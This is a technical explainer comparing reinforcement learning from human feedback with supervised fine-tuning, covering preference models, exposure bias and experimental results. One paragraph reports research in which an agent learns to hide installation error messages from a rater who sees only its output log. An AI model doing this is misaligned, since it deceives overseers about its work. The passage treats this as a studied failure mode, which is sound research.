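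To compare the two theories, Knox and colleagues needed people whose reward function they knew, so they taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost 1 or 2 dollars depending on the road, a coin added 1 dollar, and a roadblock subtracted 1. After playing, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Knox and colleagues dropped anyone who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 judgements from 50 people.

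Regret predicted the judgements better than total reward did, with an average loss on held-out data of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing gives 0.69. A loss of 0.57 means giving a typical choice a probability of only about 57%, so neither theory predicts individual judgements closely. But for a given difference in total reward between two clips, people still tended to prefer the one that left the van better placed, which total reward can't explain. The researchers had collected some of the data to help the total-reward model, and without it that model's policy did worse than moving at random. When they used all the data, both models led to near-optimal policies, and regret had a clear advantage only when there were few judgements to learn from.

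If people do judge by regret, their choices also reveal more. Knox and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.1) that with unlimited comparisons of every pair of clips, any reward that fits regret-based choices has the same best policies as the true one, even if people never make mistakes. People who make no mistakes never prefer another clip to one with zero regret, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are best. Choices based on total reward don't guarantee this. For instance, adding 2 to every step's reward doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, but it turns the robot's −1 per step into +1, and the best policy is then to avoid the goal forever.

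Most developers use the total-reward model anyway. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens if people judge by regret instead. The fitted function then approximates the optimal advantage rather than a reward. The optimal advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best action in the same state, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for every other.

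Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, because the highest possible total is 0, reached by taking the best action every time. The exact advantage is the true reward after potential shaping with $\Phi = V^*$, and it makes learning faster because the immediate reward already includes the long-term consequences. Estimation errors can cause problems, however. If the learned values around some loop in the grid add up to more than 0, the agent gains by going round it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent heads for an exit even when it should keep going. In 75 of 1,080 runs with simulated judgements, using the learned function as a reward gave a different result from taking the action with the highest learned value. In 73 of those 75 runs, the sign of the highest loop total correctly predicted which method would do better. Adding examples in which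 nothing happens after the task has ended, with a reward of 0, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

When a rater compares two finished answers to the same prompt, the two theories make the same prediction, because both answers start from the same state, nothing follows either one, and each token choice has a deterministic result. The theories differ in conversations with several turns. A clarifying question gives the user little by itself, but a rater may prefer it because it makes the next answer better. Developers usually train on the score of each reply as if the conversation ended there. This looks short-sighted if the score is a reward, but Knox and colleagues point out that choosing the reply with the highest score is correct if the score is an advantage.

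### What raters cannot see and what sways them

Biased choices can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. In the small example, the clear answer A is worth 2 and the clumsy answer B is worth 1. Suppose B is also longer, and its length sways raters as much as 1.5 extra units of reward would. They then choose B over A 62% of the time, and scores of 2, 2.5 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce every choice rate exactly. Developers can't detect the bias from the fit, and more comparisons of the same kind only make the wrong scores more precise. An agreeable tone could have the same effect if raters like being told they are right. Comparing answers of equal length would remove the length bias, but developers have to suspect it first.

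Hidden context is information that raters have and the reward model lacks, but raters can also lack information themselves. They then judge the agent by what it appears to have done. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses simple cases in which an agent carries out tasks in a computer's command line while the rater sees only a log of the output. If an installation fails, the agent can hide the error messages. A rater who isn't suspicious enough scores the clean log well, so the best policy under the learned reward is to hide errors. An agent that succeeds may also print a long, detailed log to prove it, even though the rater would prefer a short one, because the rater might otherwise underestimate its work.

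### Is the right order enough?

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, by Hao Sun, Yunyi Shen and Jean-Francois Ton, argues that a reward model is for finding good answers, so it only needs to put them in the right order, not score them exactly. Any increasing function of the true reward would do. The paper assumes only that people are right at least half the time, and more often when the true gap is larger, rather than a particular formula for the noise.

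If a better answer wins at least as often as a worse one against every opponent, the Bradley–Terry model recovers the correct order from comparisons of random pairs, whatever the exact shape of the noise, because the better answer also has the higher total of wins. This condition rules out harder cases. Raters who overvalue length can prefer a longer, worse answer to a shorter, better one more than half the time. When raters with different preferences are pooled, there may be no single true order to recover.

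Even when most people prefer the better answer in every pair, the recovered order can be wrong if some pairs are harder to judge than the gap in quality suggests. Suppose A is best and C worst, and people choose A over B 51% of the time, A over C 51% and B over C 99%. Adding up each answer's win rates gives 1.02 for A, 1.48 for B and 0.50 for C, so B again comes first. Sun, Shen and Ton propose a simpler alternative to Bradley–Terry, a classifier that looks at one answer at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. That wouldn't help here, because the classifier estimates an answer's chance of beating a random opponent, which is its Borda count.

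Whether the right order is enough also depends on how developers use the scores. It is enough for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. If the model writes A 10% of the time, at least one of four samples will be A 34% of the time, and any reward model that ranks A first will then pick it.

Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps. For the penalised objective, Halpern and colleagues give the best policy, which in the notation used here is

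$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The order of the scores determines which answers gain most relative to the reference model, but the gaps determine by how much. The rewards 2, 1, 0 and 2, 1.9, 0 already led to different policies in the earlier example, with $\beta = 1$ and the writers' shares (10%, 60% and 30%) as the reference model. A third set of scores in the same order gives a far more extreme policy:

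| Scores of A, B and C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 28% | 61% | 11% |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 15% | 79% | 6% |
| 8, 1, 0 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

No change to $\beta$ can turn one row of this table into another.

The gaps between scores also affect the speed of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning is slow when the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers that the current policy tends to write. Scores of 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00 rank A, B and C correctly, but they push the policy towards A only a hundredth as strongly as scores of 2, 1 and 0. A less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores can therefore improve the policy faster. Multiplying all the scores by 100 wouldn't help if they are close together on some prompts and spread out on others. The spread also depends on which answers the policy writes, so the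 best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

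## How does learning from comparisons differ from training on human answers?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate the answers people write, while comparisons can train it to produce the answers people prefer. The results differ whenever people can recognise better answers than they usually write. SFT also trains the model only on text that people wrote, but in use the model has to continue its own text, including any mistakes.

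### Copying the writers

The SFT loss for one demonstration is a sum over its tokens:

$$-\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each term is an ordinary prediction problem in which the model predicts the writer's next token from the text so far. This makes SFT a form of behavioural cloning, like ALVINN, which learned to predict a driver's steering from a view of the road. Jiang and colleagues trace behavioural cloning to Dean Pomerleau, who built ALVINN.

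Minimising the average loss also minimises the divergence from the writers' distribution of answers to the model's, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer exactly as often as the writers do.

In the small example, a perfect SFT model writes A 10% of the time, B 60% and C 30%. Its average reward is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.8$, the same as the writers'. A model that wrote A 80% of the time, B 15% and C 5% would average a reward of 1.75. But its SFT loss would be 2.06, compared with 0.90 for the perfect SFT model, so further SFT would push it back towards the writers' mix.

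Jiang and colleagues also describe SFT as reinforcement learning with an odd reward, which is $1/\pi(y \mid x)$ if the answer matches the demonstration word for word and zero otherwise. A good paraphrase gets no reward, and a wrong demonstration gets as much as a correct one if the model gives both the same probability. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, considers the treatment of paraphrases the most intuitive argument against SFT, but doesn't find it very convincing because SFT works well in practice.

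### What the two kinds of data contain

| | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the text | A human writer | Usually a language model |
| Skill the person needs | Writing a good answer | Judging which of two answers is better |
| What one label provides | A target for every token | One choice between two answers |
| Bad answers | Training copies them like good ones | The worse answer loses, though both may be bad |
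| Where the data lie | Among answers that people write | Mostly among answers that models write |

A demonstration contains far more information than a comparison, which supplies at most one bit. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token in a demonstration could supply up to 17 bits, so a 100-token answer could supply up to 1,700. However, much of that information concerns grammar or the writer's choice of words, while a comparison records only which answer the judge prefers.

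It isn't settled whether comparisons or demonstrations give better value for money. Comparisons are typically cheaper, but Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argues that demonstrations are always of much higher quality. "Always" is too strong for writers like those in the small example, who give a wrong answer 30% of the time. Sun also notes that privacy rules can prevent developers from sending data out for annotation.

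Goldberg finds the lack of negative examples a better argument against SFT than SFT's treatment of paraphrases. A careless teacher who gives only demonstrations can leave out an important case, and the learner may settle on the wrong rule without finding out. A learner who can propose answers and be told when they are wrong is much harder to mislead. SFT lowers the probability of answers that nobody demonstrated, because probabilities must add up to 1, but it gives the model no direct way to tell which of those answers are good and which are bad.

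For the same reason, it matters whether the answers in the data were written by people or by the model. A careful writer never invents a reference, so the demonstrations contain no invented references. If a model invents them, they will appear in the answers that people compare, and a judge who notices can choose the other answer.

### Two directions of KL divergence

SFT minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi)$, the average of $\log(\pi_E/\pi)$ over the writers' answers. This average becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to answers that writers often give, so the model has to cover all of them. The reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E)$, averages $\log(\pi/\pi_E)$ over the model's own answers. It penalises the model heavily for giving answers that people almost never write, but much less for leaving out some of the answers they do write.

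Suppose that 49% of writers answer a question in a formal tone, 49% in a casual tone, and 2% switch awkwardly between the two. Suppose also that a limited model has only two policies available, neither of which can reproduce this mix.

| | Formal | Switches tone | Casual | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_E \,\|\, \pi)$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_E)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 49% | 2% | 49% | | |
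| Spread-out policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Concentrated policy | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

SFT selects the spread-out policy, which switches tone in a third of its answers even though writers hardly ever do. The divergence in the opposite direction favours the concentrated policy, which leaves out casual answers but rarely produces a bad answer. If the model could match the writers exactly, both divergences would be zero and the direction wouldn't matter.

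Developers can also use the opposite direction with demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues point out that this requires fresh answers from the model during training. Sun adds that nobody knows the writers' exact probabilities, so a second network has to estimate them by learning to tell the writers' answers from the model's.

The penalty in RLHF starts from the policy, and the whole penalised objective amounts to a divergence in the same direction. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy under that objective, and $Z$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\hat r/\beta}$ over all answers, then

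$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Maximising the left side therefore minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. This direction of the divergence gives only a small penalty for leaving out part of the target, but the change of target usually matters more. If the reference model copies the writers above, the reward model scores formal answers 2 higher than the rest, and $\beta = 0.5$, then $\pi^*$ is formal 98% of the time. The SFT target would be that formal only if 98% of the writers were formal.

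### How small errors build up

An SFT model learns to continue text that people wrote, but in use it continues text that it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The same problem affects a driving system trained on recordings of good drivers. If the car drifts towards the edge of the lane, the system gets a view of the road that rarely appears in the recordings, so its next action is more likely to be wrong.

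In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, and the learner chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in states that the expert visits. Each wrong action costs 1. In the worst case, one mistake takes the learner somewhere unfamiliar, and every later action is wrong too. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and there are then $T-t+1$ wrong actions. The expected cost is therefore at most

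$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of the length. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected cost would be only $\varepsilon T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ and 200 steps, the learner would make 0.2 mistakes on average if they were independent, and about 19 in the worst case. Doubling the length doubles the first number to 0.4 but raises the second to about 71.

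By the same reasoning, if each token has a 1% chance of taking a language model out of familiar text, only $0.99^{200}$, or 13%, of 200-token answers stay within familiar text throughout. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts that Yann LeCun made an argument of this form about language models in 2023.

Ross and Bagnell developed a remedy called DAgger with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011. The learner drives, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on these corrections along with the earlier data. Repeating this teaches the learner to recover from its mistakes. If a single wrong action adds at most $\mu$ to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the expected cost falls to about $\mu\varepsilon T$. This is a large improvement when a driver can steer back into the lane, but no improvement when one mistake sends the car off a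 cliff.

DAgger is awkward to use with human writers because they would have to continue many half-finished answers. Another language model can provide this guidance more easily. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) uses on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model supplies target probabilities for the next token at each position. RLHF also trains on the model's own answers, but it usually provides one score for the whole answer instead of a correction at each token.

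### Does the argument apply to text?

The quadratic bound treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed, but longer demonstrations also contain more training data. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, account for this by looking at whole runs instead of single steps. Let $\rho$ be the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once during a run, and assume that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Both follow the same path until the first disagreement, so $\rho$ is the same whichever of them is in control. The learner loses reward only in runs with a disagreement, and it loses at most $R$ in each, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, so its average shortfall is at most $R\rho$.

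Foster and colleagues then show that training with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, keeps $\rho$ small. With $n$ demonstrations and a choice among $|\Pi|$ policies, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The length $T$ doesn't appear. If an answer gets a single score between 0 and 1, longer answers need no more demonstrations than short ones, as long as they don't require a larger set of policies. In the earlier forecast, the 1% chance per token would fall to about 0.1% for answers ten times as long. Foster and colleagues also prove that without further assumptions about the policies, no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on this in general.

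Human writers answer the same prompt in different ways, so they don't fit the assumption of a predictable expert. With less predictable experts, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, and halving it can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The length of the answer still doesn't affect the number of demonstrations needed if the whole answer gets one bounded score, but that number can again grow with the square of the length if every step has its own reward.

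In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer runs didn't noticeably increase the shortfall. But the shortfall did grow with length in the test closest to text, where a model had to close a series of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute the increase to the task itself, because longer strings need a more complex policy.

The result also requires that the learner could in principle copy the expert exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies learners that can't, and finds that an efficient algorithm is unlikely to substantially avoid error that grows with length in the worst case. Even when an exact copy is possible, training may not find it. Zeng and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee that training a large neural network will minimise the SFT loss exactly, and they know of no study of how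 the remaining error affects performance.

Mistakes in the demonstrations are a further problem for behavioural cloning. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, assume that noise replaces each of the expert's actions with probability $\eta$, and that the learner wants to match the expert's noise-free performance. A demonstration of $T$ actions has a probability of $(1-\eta)^T$ of containing no noise, and the number of demonstrations that behavioural cloning needs grows roughly as $1/(1-\eta)^T$. With 1% noise, this factor is about 7.5 for 200 tokens and more than 23,000 for 1,000 tokens. If the learner can ask the noisy expert about the learner's own answers, the number of rounds needed grows no faster than the square of the length. In tests on arithmetic and school mathematics problems, on-policy distillation did much better than SFT when the teacher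 was noisy and about as well when it was not.

Recovering from a mistake is also different in text than in driving. A model can't erase a token, so a wrong one stays in its input for the rest of the answer, which makes recovery look harder than steering back into a lane. But the model can write a correction in the next sentence, and pretraining has included plenty of imperfect text, so a clumsy phrase needn't make its input unlike what it was trained on. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This is reasonable when an answer is compared with a reference token by token, but not when a reader only needs the conclusion to be right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that LeCun's formula is accurate only if token errors are independent, and cites evidence that error rates fall at some points in a text.

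### Exposure bias in recent models

Researchers measuring exposure bias have to separate it from the errors a model would make anyway. *DistillLens* (2026) does this by measuring how much a student model's predictions differ from a teacher's after text the student wrote, then subtracting the error expected without exposure bias.

How much accumulated errors matter seems to depend on the data. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites evidence that they may not matter much for text, but finds a considerable loss of quality when a model generates audio tokens. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) tested a model that generates stock market messages. Over 500 messages, the gap between generated and real data became 3.1 times as large. More training on recorded messages did not clearly change this growth, but training on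 a signal that scored whole sequences cut the accumulated excess by 26%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a related problem in language models. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without intermediate reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

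To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a set share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they too got worse when the history contained mistakes. This differs from the driving case because the models needn't be in an unfamiliar situation. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text treats a history full of mistakes as a sign that more will follow.

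Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the correct total instead of the most likely continuation. But the setup also removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, and deleting the history helped ordinary models too, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

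Error rates can also become low enough that compounding matters little over practical lengths. In the same study, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent, that would be about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

### Copying answers the model doesn't know

In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that SFT can train a model to make things up, even when the demonstrations are correct. According to The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning how to produce answers from it. Suppose a demonstration answers a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with "sci-fi". If the graph already contains this fact, the model learns to answer from it. Another demonstration might give "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If that fact is missing from the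 graph, the model learns to answer confidently without the information it needs.

Goldberg says that a model trained on an answer it doesn't know might memorise that answer, which does no harm. The danger is that it generalises and learns to answer every question of that kind, whether or not it knows the answer. Conversely, if the demonstration says "I don't know" but the model does know, it learns to withhold information.

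The writers can't avoid this by being more careful, because they don't know which facts the model has learned. DAgger wouldn't solve it either, since an expert correcting the model's answer would still supply "Solo". Schulman expected the same problem when a small model is trained on answers from a larger one that has learned more, as Alpaca was with answers from an OpenAI model.

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so it can discourage guessing. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −3. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth

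$$p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$$

on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above 75%. To use this rule, the model needs some internal indication of how likely it is to be right. Schulman thought that language models have one, at least for simple questions. He proposed using SFT to teach a model how to express uncertainty, then reinforcement learning to teach it when. Goldberg gives a practical reason for this order: if the model never writes "I don't know", reinforcement learning has nothing to reward.

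Human comparisons provide this signal imperfectly. If people chose without mistakes, their choices would reveal only the order of these three scores, not the gaps between them that determine when to guess. Schulman acknowledged that OpenAI's reward model, trained on rankings, did not effectively signal how much better one answer was than another. He also said that people often reward what sounds right because they may lack the information to check it.

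The evidence about hallucination is mixed. Readers of Goldberg's post pointed to OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, in which SFT models hallucinated less than pretrained or RLHF models. Another reader replied that SFT's advantage over RLHF appeared only at the largest model size. These results count against a general claim that RLHF reduces hallucination, but they don't directly test Schulman's argument, which is about questions the model must answer from memory. The results cover details that a model invents when working from a supplied text, such as when summarizing it.

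Some readers also doubted that fine-tuning on a fact the model lacks teaches it to guess. Fine-tuning usually changes the whole network, so it might instead add the missing fact, as pretraining does. Experiments are needed to determine which happens, although Goldberg calls his argument provable.

Goldberg also suggests a way to use human answers without copying them. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as the human one. The first model can then score well for a correct answer in its own words and badly for a wrong guess.

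## When can reinforcement learning on a learned reward do better than the human answers, and when does it fail?

Reinforcement learning on a learned reward can do better than the human answers when the reward model correctly gives higher scores to answers that are better than those people usually write, and the policy already produces such answers some of the time. It fails when the policy learns to give answers that the reward model scores too highly. The formula for the best policy explains both results.

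### The penalised objective and its solution

For each prompt, RLHF maximises $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the average learned reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In practice, the training program subtracts $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the score of each answer the policy writes, which averages to $\beta$ times the KL divergence over many answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

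The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

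(Direct preference optimisation starts from this rearrangement.) If we put this expression into the objective, the reference model cancels, leaving $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$.

If A scores 1 more than B, the formula multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.72 when $\beta=1$ and 7.39 when $\beta=0.5$. In the small example, the writers produce one A for every six Bs, so with $\beta=0.5$ the policy produces about 1.2 As for every B.

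Suppose the learned rewards of A, B and C are exactly 2, 1 and 0, and the reference model copies the writers perfectly.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward | KL divergence from the writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, or perfect imitation | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.80 | 0 |
| $\beta=1$ | 28% | 61% | 11% | 1.16 | 0.18 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 54% | 43% | 3% | 1.51 | 0.69 |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 1.90 | 1.79 |

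### Where the improvement comes from

Part of the improvement comes from the generation–verification gap. Most of the writers can't produce A, but they can recognise that it is better than B, and their comparisons record this. Developers can use a similar gap between models. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train a policy with 175 billion, because larger reward models need more compute and could be unstable.

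The rest comes from making rare answers common. Perfect imitation would keep A at 10% however good it is, whereas reinforcement learning can raise its share as long as it scores higher. The increase depends on both the difference in scores and how often the reference model already writes A. If readers couldn't tell A from B, the two answers would get the same score and their odds would stay at one to six. If the reference model wrote A only 0.01% of the time, training with $\beta=0.5$ would raise that to just 0.1%.

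Real training also struggles with rare answers because it learns only from answers the policy writes. If A has a probability of 0.01%, it appears about once in 10,000 samples. An answer with zero probability never appears, and the formula keeps its probability at zero. Demonstrations from people or stronger models can supply answers the policy wouldn't find by itself. Jiang and colleagues describe ReLIFT, which alternates reinforcement learning with SFT on such demonstrations for the hardest questions.

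In the table, the policy beats the average writer but never the best one, because A is also a human answer. To beat every demonstrator, a policy has to do something none of them did. A neural network can do this by combining parts of what it has learned in new ways, and the early experiments with games and robots tested whether this happens.

### Games and simulated robots

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents using comparisons and no demonstrations. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents that learned from 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a program that knew the true reward, the agents did slightly better than those trained on that reward directly. The researchers suggest that with the learned reward, agents received reward earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to success.

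The results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, an agent rarely passes another car by chance, so it learns little from the game's score. People rewarded any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their choices beat the one trained on the score. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human choices never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

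These experiments compared a learned reward with the true one, so they don't show how RLHF compares with imitation. But one of them had no obvious demonstrator to imitate. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which one person made in less than an hour.

T-REX tested directly whether an agent can beat its demonstrators. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, recorded 12 games by partly trained agents for each of eight Atari titles and ranked them by score. They hid the score from the reward model and fitted it to pairs of clips with the Bradley–Terry loss, treating the clip from the better game as the winner. A new agent then trained on the learned reward. It beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and more than doubled its score in four.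 These are five of the results:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

In these games, the cloning method copied good and bad recordings alike and didn't use the rankings, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of learning a reward. On simulated robots, Brown and colleagues gave the cloning method only the best recording, and T-REX still did better in six of eight settings.

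Human data gave weaker results. When online workers ranked the demonstrations, they agreed with the true order on 63% to 88% of pairs, and T-REX beat the demonstrations in five of eight games. In a separate test with demonstrations by novice human players, T-REX beat the best demonstration in three of five games.

The Q\*bert agent learned to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that no demonstration contained. But the learned reward tracked the true score poorly in that game, so the result was partly luck. In Hero the learned reward was also poor, and the agent scored nothing.

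*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduced D-REX, a method that needs no human rankings. D-REX adds noise to a cloned policy and ranks the results by assuming that more noise means worse play. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that this assumption may not hold in complex tasks. It also argues that T-REX and D-REX both train on a fixed reward, which can mislead an agent in states the demonstrations never covered. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues used both human preferences and demonstrations, and their agents beat an imitation baseline in seven of nine games.

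### Summaries and instructions

Stiennon and colleagues tested this in text by training models to summarise Reddit posts. People on Reddit often end a long post with their own short summary, which gave the researchers about 123,000 demonstrations. They fine-tuned models on these, collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries, fitted a reward model and trained policies against it. Labellers preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times the size.

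The labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. The larger RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, got the top mark for 45% of its summaries, about twice the posters' 23%. The SFT model of the same size, which was trained to imitate the posters, came close to them at 20%.

Some of this gain came from length, because the RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which tend to cover more of the post. After the researchers controlled for length, the preference for RLHF fell by about 5 percentage points, though labellers still preferred the larger model's summaries to the posters' own about 65% of the time.

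The larger model also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, despite having no training on news. However, Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of hours of labellers' time on comparisons and couldn't afford to collect an equally expensive set of high-quality demonstrations as a control. Training on carefully written summaries might have closed part of the gap.

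The experiment also shows why a separate reward model is useful. An SFT model can rank summaries by the probability it assigns to each. When labellers compared two summaries from the RLHF policy, this ranking agreed with their choice no more often than chance, while the reward model agreed 62% of the time.

InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to general instructions. Labellers preferred answers from its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the models had just learned the tastes of particular labellers. People who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. Reward models trained on four groups of labellers predicted the choices of a fifth group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

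Reinforcement learning also lowered accuracy on some public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and translation. Mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning stage greatly reduced these drops without lowering the labellers' ratings.

### How much of the gain is repaired imitation?

Even if these results are right, RLHF may not usually improve on good human answers. It can improve on them only if the learned reward is accurate enough and the demonstrations are poor enough. Training can exploit errors in the reward model, and developers now put a lot of effort into writing good demonstrations. In Meta's Llama 2 work, the reward model already gave the model produced by SFT on carefully written answers scores close to those of the later RLHF models.

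On this view, much of the benefit may come from correcting exposure bias. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own answers, so it could reduce compounding errors even if the policy never produced an answer better than the demonstrations.

The summary experiment gives a rough way to separate the two effects. A perfect imitator would win half its comparisons against the people it imitates, so repairing imitation could raise the SFT model's win rate from 43% to about 50%, but it couldn't explain the 11 points from there to 61%. If length accounts for 5 of those points, about 6 remain for the small model and about 15 for the larger one. Part of the gain was therefore a real improvement on the demonstrations.

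But that comparison favours RLHF, because the demonstrators were Reddit users adding a quick summary to their own posts, so the sceptic's second condition plainly held. InstructGPT's demonstrators were trained contractors, and the evidence that RLHF did better than they did is weaker. InstructGPT's 73% win rate was against the SFT model, not the contractors' own answers, so we can't tell how much of it came from correcting the SFT model's errors in imitating them.

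As of November 2026, Lambert still considers it hard to say what RLHF adds. He associates it mainly with style and subtle preferences, and with a smaller gain in capability.

### Comparisons that use an automatic checker

Recent comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The reward is then right about whatever the program checks, but the results are not evidence about learned rewards.

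In 2025, Chu and colleagues argued that models trained with SFT tend to memorise their training data, while those trained with reinforcement learning generalise better to new situations. One of their tests was a card game in which a model has to combine four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the harder test they count as 11, 12 and 13, which is meant to show whether the model has learned to do the arithmetic or has only memorised patterns involving 10.

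Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, used the same game to look at when the difference arises. They tested two models repeatedly, first during SFT and then during reinforcement learning. These are the success rates under the changed rule:

| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
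| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

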